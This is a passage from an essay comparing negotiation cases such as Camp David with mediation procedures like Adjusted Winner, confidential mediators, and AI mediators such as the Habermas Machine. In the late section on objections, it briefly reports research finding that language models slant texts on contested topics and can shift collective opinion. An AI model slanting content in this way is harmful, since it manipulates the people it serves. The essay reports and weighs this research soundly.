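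The United States also applied pressure. Mahmood reports in *Sadat and Camp David Reappraised* that the Egyptians came because they believed the United States had agreed to support their basic positions. One of them, Hasan al-Tuhamy, remembered that Carter enraged them when he opened the first full meeting by saying everything was negotiable. When Sadat packed to leave on the eleventh day, Carter, by his own account, told him that leaving would end the friendship between their countries.

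Safty (1991), in *Sadat's Negotiations with the United States and Israel*, attributes much of Egypt's situation to Sadat's worldview. Carter had hoped to put combined Arab, Soviet and American pressure on Israel at an international conference, but Sadat undermined the plan by siding with Israel against a unified Arab delegation. A leader with different beliefs might have demanded more for the Palestinians or made no agreement.

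The Sinai terms have lasted. The two countries signed a treaty in March 1979, and Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982. The promise to keep tanks out of the desert is easier to believe because an international force watches the zones and any large movement would give Israel warning. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST, an archive of diplomats' recollections, remembered fears that the treaty would bring Sadat down. Soldiers opposed to his government assassinated him in 1981, but his successor kept the treaty.

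### The questions that Camp David left open

The leaders had much less success with the West Bank and Gaza. Smithsonian Magazine's *Two Weeks at Camp David* reports that Sadat believed both belonged to the Palestinians, while Begin called the West Bank by its biblical names, Judea and Samaria, and insisted that God had given the land to the Jews. Demilitarisation could not satisfy a claim to the land itself. The accords promised the inhabitants "full autonomy" for five years and left the final status of the territories to later negotiations. No Palestinian representatives attended the summit, the Palestine Liberation Organization rejected the result, and Jordan refused to join the autonomy talks, which had lapsed by 1982.

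The negotiators drafted a common paragraph on Jerusalem but dropped it near the end of the summit, replacing it with separate letters that made each leader's position clear. Sadat wrote to Carter that the Arab part of the city should be under Arab sovereignty, and Begin wrote to him that the whole city was Israel's indivisible capital.

Carter and Begin also had at least one real misunderstanding. Carter left believing that Begin had promised to build no new West Bank settlements until the autonomy talks ended, but Begin maintained that he had promised only a three-month freeze. Historians still disagree about whether Begin misled Carter or Carter heard what he hoped to hear. The accords might have collapsed before the signing if the two men had cleared the matter up.

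### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the parties understood | What they agreed | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston talks | Each other's reasons, in depth | Rules for talking, and nothing about abortion | Mutual respect, and firmer convictions |
| Universal Declaration | That governments had different reasons and objections | A list of rights that bound nobody | The list, and disputes about its meaning |
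| Resolution 242 | That each side read it differently | The wording | The wording, and the quarrel over it |
| Camp David: Sinai | What each side needed most | Return of the land, with demilitarised zones | The treaty |
| Camp David: West Bank and Gaza | That their claims clashed | To negotiate later | Very little of the plan |

The people who understood each other best did not make the most durable agreement. The Boston women spent years learning each other's reasons and came to like one another. Begin and Sadat got on so badly that Carter kept them apart for most of the summit and carried proposals between them. Their Sinai agreement lasted because its terms were precise, each country could check whether the other kept them, and both had more to lose than to gain by breaking them. The two leaders needed accurate knowledge of a few things the other side wanted, and for much of the time it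 was enough for Carter to have that knowledge.

But these cases are famous partly because of how they turned out. The Cairo Review (2019) counts 61 pages about the summit in the memoirs of Carter's secretary of state, 77 in those of his national security adviser and a 35-page chapter by Carter's wife, besides whole books by others. People rarely write this much about talks that achieved nothing. Similarly, a dialogue group that soon breaks up in anger is unlikely to write a joint newspaper article.

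Suppose that 100 such groups meet and 10 succeed. If 8 of the successful groups publish an account but only 2 of the other 90 do, a reader who finds these 10 accounts will conclude that dialogue works 80% of the time, when it works 10% of the time. These figures are invented. Nobody can calculate the real ones because no one has a list of all the groups that met.

Even a complete list would not show what would have happened without the talks. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador to Israel, told ADST that Begin and Sadat both accepted Carter's invitation immediately. Sadat had already visited Jerusalem in 1977, so perhaps Egypt and Israel would have made peace over Sinai anyway, a few years later and with less American money, but they might also have fought again.

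The Camp David talks provide the closest thing to a controlled comparison. Over thirteen days, the same two leaders and the same mediator reached agreement on Sinai but not on the West Bank. An earlier conversation suggests that Israel's values made part of the difference. In The Cairo Review's *Reflections on Camp David at 40*, William Quandt, who worked on Carter's staff, recalls a 1977 meeting with Begin's predecessor, Yitzhak Rabin. Rabin told Carter that his only interest in the West Bank was security, and Quandt remembers thinking that Israel might then be able to trade land for peace there too. Voters replaced Rabin's party with Begin's that May.

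Rabin's remark was private, and he risked nothing by making it, so it is uncertain how much land he would have given up. The two territories also differed in other ways. Sinai is a wide, thinly populated desert that Egypt could take back, whereas the West Bank lies next to Israel's main cities, and the Palestinians who lived there took no part in the negotiations.

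## Procedures that build one model of everyone's preferences

In some procedures, each party tells a mediator or computer program what it wants, and the mediator or program combines their reports into a proposed agreement. The parties do not have to understand each other. For much of the Camp David summit, for example, only Carter needed to know what both Begin and Sadat would accept. However, each party may gain by giving a false report.

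### Dividing by points

Political scientist Steven Brams and mathematician Alan Taylor devised Adjusted Winner, a procedure for two parties with several things to divide. According to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015), people have used it in divorce settlements, and researchers have proposed it for disputes over borders and water.

Suppose A and B are divorcing and own a house, some savings and a boat. Each distributes 100 points among the three.

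| | House | Savings | Boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's points | 60 | 25 | 15 |
| B's points | 20 | 45 | 35 |

Each item first goes to whoever gave it more points, so A gets the house, worth 60, and B gets the savings and the boat, worth 80. B then gives A part of what it holds until their totals are equal, starting with the item for which the ratio of B's points to A's is lowest, which is the savings, at 45 to 25. If B gives A a fraction *t* of the savings, A has 60 + 25*t* and B has 80 − 45*t*. These are equal when *t* is 2/7, which leaves each with about 67 points. Splitting every item in half would have given each 50.

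When both parties report honestly, the result is Pareto-optimal, neither would rather have the other's share, and the procedure splits at most one item. Harsanyi's theorem leaves open how much weight each party's preferences get relative to the other's. Equalising the totals sets that weight, here at about 0.64 for A.

Now suppose B finds out A's points and reports 55 for the house, 28 for the savings and 17 for the boat. B still wins the savings and the boat, but seems to care about them only slightly more than A does. By the reported points, A has 60 and B has 45, so A has to give B 13% of the house. By their real values, B ends up with about 83 points and A with about 52.

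B's lie moves points from A to B but leaves the outcome Pareto-optimal. Aziz and colleagues prove that an honest party always gets at least half of the total by its own valuation, so B could not have pushed A below 50. They also show that there is always a near-equilibrium of this kind, in which one party is honest and the other reports almost the same points.

A could do the same to B. If A learned B's points and reported 25, 43 and 32, A would get about 76 and B about 52. The worst result comes when each lies and expects the other to be honest.

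| Who lies | A's real points | B's real points |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67 | 67 |
| B only | 52 | 83 |
| A only | 76 | 52 |
| Both | 33 | 33 |

In the last row, A gets the boat and most of the savings, and B gets the house, because each claimed to want what the other wants. They would have done better to split everything in half. This outcome is not an equilibrium, because either would change their report after seeing the other's. But if they each fill in a form once, in secret, they may not get the chance to revise it.

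So a model of what everyone wants must be based on honest answers as well as detailed ones. The better the parties know each other, the easier it is for them to lie well, so people divorcing after twenty years of marriage may be unusually good at it.

Even when both sides assign points honestly, the procedure ignores what each could get without a deal. If B expected a court to award a share worth 70, B would refuse the fair-looking 67. The procedure also adds up points item by item, so it cannot represent the settlers in Ginges's experiments, for whom extra money made a deal worse. Aziz and colleagues cite an analysis which found that the Camp David agreement was very close to what Adjusted Winner would have produced, but the analysts had to supply the points themselves because neither government had submitted any.

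### What a confidential mediator can and cannot do

An ambitious lie is risky for B if the mediator keeps A's points secret. Suppose B reports 55, 28 and 17 as before, but A's points are really 40, 35 and 25. B then wins the house, which B hardly wants, and ends up with about 24 points instead of the 57.5 that honesty would have given. Secrecy does not remove the temptation to lie altogether, because B may have a fair idea of what A wants.

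Confidentiality may also let a mediator who can only make recommendations prevent as much fighting as an arbitrator who can impose terms, as Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015) showed. The mediator does this by learning each side's secret and passing on only part of it.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the idea at Columbia University with 144 participants. In one version, two players shared 100 points, and each was equally likely to be strong or weak. If they fought, the total shrank to 70. A strong player took all 70 against a weak one, and players of equal strength got 35 each. Each player privately told a computer whether they were strong or weak, and the computer followed a published rule.

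| What the players said | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Recommended 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Recommended 70–30 in favour of the strong player five times in eight, otherwise 50–50 |
| Both strong | Recommended 50–50 half the time, otherwise refused to mediate, which meant a fight |

A strong player who knew that the opponent was weak would reject 50–50 and fight for 70. Under this rule, a strong player who is offered 50–50 can't tell whether the opponent is weak. If everyone is honest, the opponent has a 3/7 chance of being weak and a 4/7 chance of being strong, so fighting is worth 3/7 × 70 + 4/7 × 35 = 50, and the player may as well accept. The refusals keep weak players from gaining by lying. A weak player who claims to be strong gets better offers, but may also end up fighting a strong opponent and get nothing, so honesty and lying are both worth 43.75. If everybody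 is honest and accepts, there is peace 87.5% of the time.

The computer mediator made people more honest. In this version, 57% of weak players admitted their weakness to the computer, while 31% admitted it when they talked directly to their opponent. In another version, where only a third of players were strong, the figures were 64% and 30%. But peace was no more frequent with the computer than without it, and it was less frequent than the theory predicted in both versions.

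The scheme is fragile. If just one weak player in ten claims to be strong, a strong player who is offered 50–50 should think it slightly more likely that the opponent is weak. Fighting is then worth about 50.3, so the strong player should reject the offer. The players' mistakes in the experiment lost them little but caused many fights.

This theory is about disputes in which each side's strength is hidden. Casella and colleagues cite earlier work by Fey and Ramsay, which found that a mediator cannot improve on direct talks when the hidden information is how much each side would suffer from a conflict. How much a side would suffer depends partly on what it values, so the best theoretical case for a confidential mediator may apply least to disputes in which the parties' values are hidden.

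### Improving a deal that already exists

People might be more candid if they had less to lose. In *Post-settlement settlements*, the Harvard economist Howard Raiffa suggested that negotiators look for a better agreement after they have reached one. A third party talks to each side in confidence and proposes a different agreement. The original stands unless both sides prefer the new one.

If Ruth and Tom had settled on the hotel by mistake, such a person could hear from both and propose the garden café, which is worth 25 points more to Ruth and 30 more to Tom. Neither would risk going hungry by being frank, because they could still fall back on the hotel.

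Weiss's *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* describes a simpler form in which the parties ask each other whether they can improve the agreement. This requires them to reveal more, though people who have just agreed may be more willing to do so. The Tilburg bargaining experiment suggested that people who choose to share information may also deal with each other more easily.

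The veto protects each side from a deal worse than the first agreement, but not from a one-sided deal. Suppose A and B had first agreed to split everything equally. If B then lied to the third party, the proposal would give B 83 and A 52, and A would accept it because 52 is more than 50. Ruth could likewise try to steer the proposal towards the trattoria, which is worth 100 to her and is still slightly better than the hotel for Tom. If the parties know that a second round is coming, each also has more reason to fight hard in the first, because the first agreement will become the fallback.

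### The Habermas Machine

All these procedures need people to put their wishes into numbers or choose between a few options. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text, can instead work from what people write in their own words. A team mostly from the AI company Google DeepMind published the largest early test of this approach in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher.

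In groups of about five, people in Britain each wrote a short paragraph giving their opinion and reasons on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talked to each other. One language model then wrote many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each person would rank them. The program counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the statements that did best. Members ranked those statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, and then chose between revised versions. The experiments had 5,734 participants.

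The second language model is the model of everyone's preferences. When the team removed parts of the system to test their effects, they found that this simulated election contributed most to how strongly people endorsed the statements. An earlier version added up predicted scores instead of counting rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) object in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that adding scores raises the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's, and rewards exaggeration. Rankings avoid both problems but don't record how strongly people feel.

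To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six in which one member acted as mediator. The mediators had some training and were promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The revised statements gave minority opinions about 36% of the weight, although minorities averaged 29% of the group.

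People's views also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of the group on one side of a question from the percentage on the other, and this gap grew by about eight points on average. When one person in a group split three to two joins the majority, the gap grows by 40 points, so the average change is like one person switching in one of every five such groups. In one set of groups, the share with unanimous views rose from 23% to 39%. In about 60% of rounds, though, participants said their own view had not changed.

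The most relevant result for mistake theory comes from a control experiment in which another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions but saw no group statement. Their agreement did not change. Knowing what the others thought, and why, was not enough to bring these people together, whereas seeing a proposed common position brought other participants slightly closer. The machine may not be essential, because in an exploratory analysis the researchers found a similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

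The team then ran a three-week online assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Opinion moved in a consistent direction on five of nine questions. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, for example, rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit, which people had been arguing about for years, did not change.

### Objections and newer systems

Many critics object to the machine's aim rather than its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said discussion should be steered towards consensus. Habermas wanted people to be convinced by the same reasons, as his exchange with Rawls showed. A statement that people endorse for different private reasons is closer to what Sunstein had in mind. Palomo Hernández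 adds that choosing what to optimise, which data to train on and how to count votes means taking a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion, which people who never meet cannot form.

Another worry is that an AI mediator may slant the statements it writes. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) tested several families of language models and found that they slant texts on contested topics in consistent directions when people ask for help drafting or improving those texts. Its simulations suggest that such a slant can spread through a social network and shift opinion. Tessler and colleagues found no sign in their own experiments that slanted statements explained the changes in people's views. That is reassuring about their specially trained system,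 but not about the general-purpose chatbots that a town council would be more likely to use.

Some groups may also decline to take part, and the model would then omit their preferences. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which telling people that AI would be involved in a deliberation made some groups much less willing to accept it.

The 2026 paper by Tessler and colleagues says that relatively little empirical work has tested whether such systems are effective. It warns that a machine designed to win the approval of thousands of people might write short, bland statements with almost no content. It suggests working upwards instead, from tables of ten people to clusters of tables, so that participants can check each step. It also acknowledges that the method assumes people sincerely report what they think. Someone who learned how the machine works might write a more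 extreme opinion than they hold to pull the statement their way, much as B misreported the points.

Some newer systems also take over the participants' part of the work. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate for people, who otherwise have to read, write and come back as a discussion develops. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared groups of language models with the human groups they were imitating and found that the models agreed too readily. The task didn't involve a dispute about values, so the error might be smaller or larger in politics. But if representatives agree more easily than the people they represent, they will accept agreements that those people reject.

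Pol.is, an online platform, maps disagreement instead of looking for a single statement. People vote on each other's comments, and the platform uses the votes to identify which groups exist and where they differ. It leaves open what to do about those differences.

### How well a program can predict one person

A mediator of this kind is only as good as its predictions about individuals. Researchers test these predictions with a "digital twin", a language model that uses one person's past answers to predict that person's answers to new questions.

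People don't always give the same answers when asked again two weeks later, so some studies divide a twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency. If someone repeats 80% of their answers, a twin that predicts 68% of their answers correctly scores 0.85. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports another team's scores on this measure. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on questions from a large American social survey, and 0.86 when they were also given survey answers. Twins built only from facts such as age and sex scored 0.74, so a long interview added only 0.09. Economic games, where people make choices about money, are closer to bargaining than opinion surveys are, and there the score was only 0.66.

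More data does not always produce a better twin. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a widely used test in which 2,058 people answered about 500 questions and twins had to predict the answers to 88 that researchers held back. Studies disagree about whether a summary of a person's answers works as well as the full record. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selected the answers that were relevant to a set of questions about product prices. In one wave of the survey, a small language model predicted 62% of the answers to those questions exactly when it used this selection, compared with 57% when it used the full record.

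The errors are also systematic. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins overestimated how much people care about sustainability and transparent leadership in an employer, and underestimated how much they care about developing their careers. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) found that twins reasoned more deliberately than the people they copied. A program like that may predict that people will accept sensible trades that they will refuse out of pride.

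In the divorce example, suppose a program wrongly predicts A's points as 40, 35 and 25, but predicts B's correctly. Adjusted Winner would then give A the house and half the savings, and the program would report 57.5 points each. In reality A would have 72.5 and B 57.5. The mistake about A's points would leave B worse off, and B could not detect it from the program's report.

### Endorsing a statement and accepting a settlement

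The people who used the Habermas Machine endorsed paragraphs without giving anything up or being bound by the text. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. In a later paper, they say the machine is intended to produce material for further discussion, negotiation or votes, not binding policies. Ruth and Tom could both endorse a statement that a good evening needs pleasant food and some respect for each other's tastes without having settled where to eat.

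Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, studied something closer to a settlement. They had 164 Americans play an online seller, while a language model played a customer who claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. Each side had posted a bad review of the other. Sellers divided 100 points among avoiding a refund, getting the customer's review removed, keeping their own review up and receiving an apology. They earned a bonus based on what they achieved, but got nothing if the two sides did not agree.

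Both sides could gain by trading. The customer gave 57 points to a full refund and 14 to keeping the bad review up. The average seller gave 39 to avoiding the refund and 30 to having the review removed. If the seller paid half the refund and the customer removed the review, the customer would get 28.5 points on these two issues and the seller about 50. With no refund and the review still up, the customer would get 14 and the seller 39.

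Disputes had no mediator, another participant as mediator or an AI mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' points. The AI suggested a trade at 38% of its opportunities to speak and the human mediators at 7%, so mediators who could see everyone's preferences did not always use them to suggest trades. The AI's messages also made sellers sound less angry or upset in a language model's ratings of the conversations. When the two sides' priorities differed most, disputants seemed to gain more in total with the AI than with a human mediator, but this result was borderline (p = 0.056).

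| Mediator | Disputes | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 54% |
| Another participant | 50 | 58% |
| AI | 55 | 47% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, and the human mediators were beginners. It therefore gives no clear evidence that a mediator who knows both sides' priorities makes people more likely to settle, though such a mediator may help those who do settle find better terms.

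Hale and Gratch also asked the sellers to state their priorities again after the dispute, and the two sets of answers were only moderately correlated (0.58). Some of the difference may be due to carelessness, but a few minutes of argument may also have changed what the sellers wanted most. A mediator working from the first list would miss any such change.
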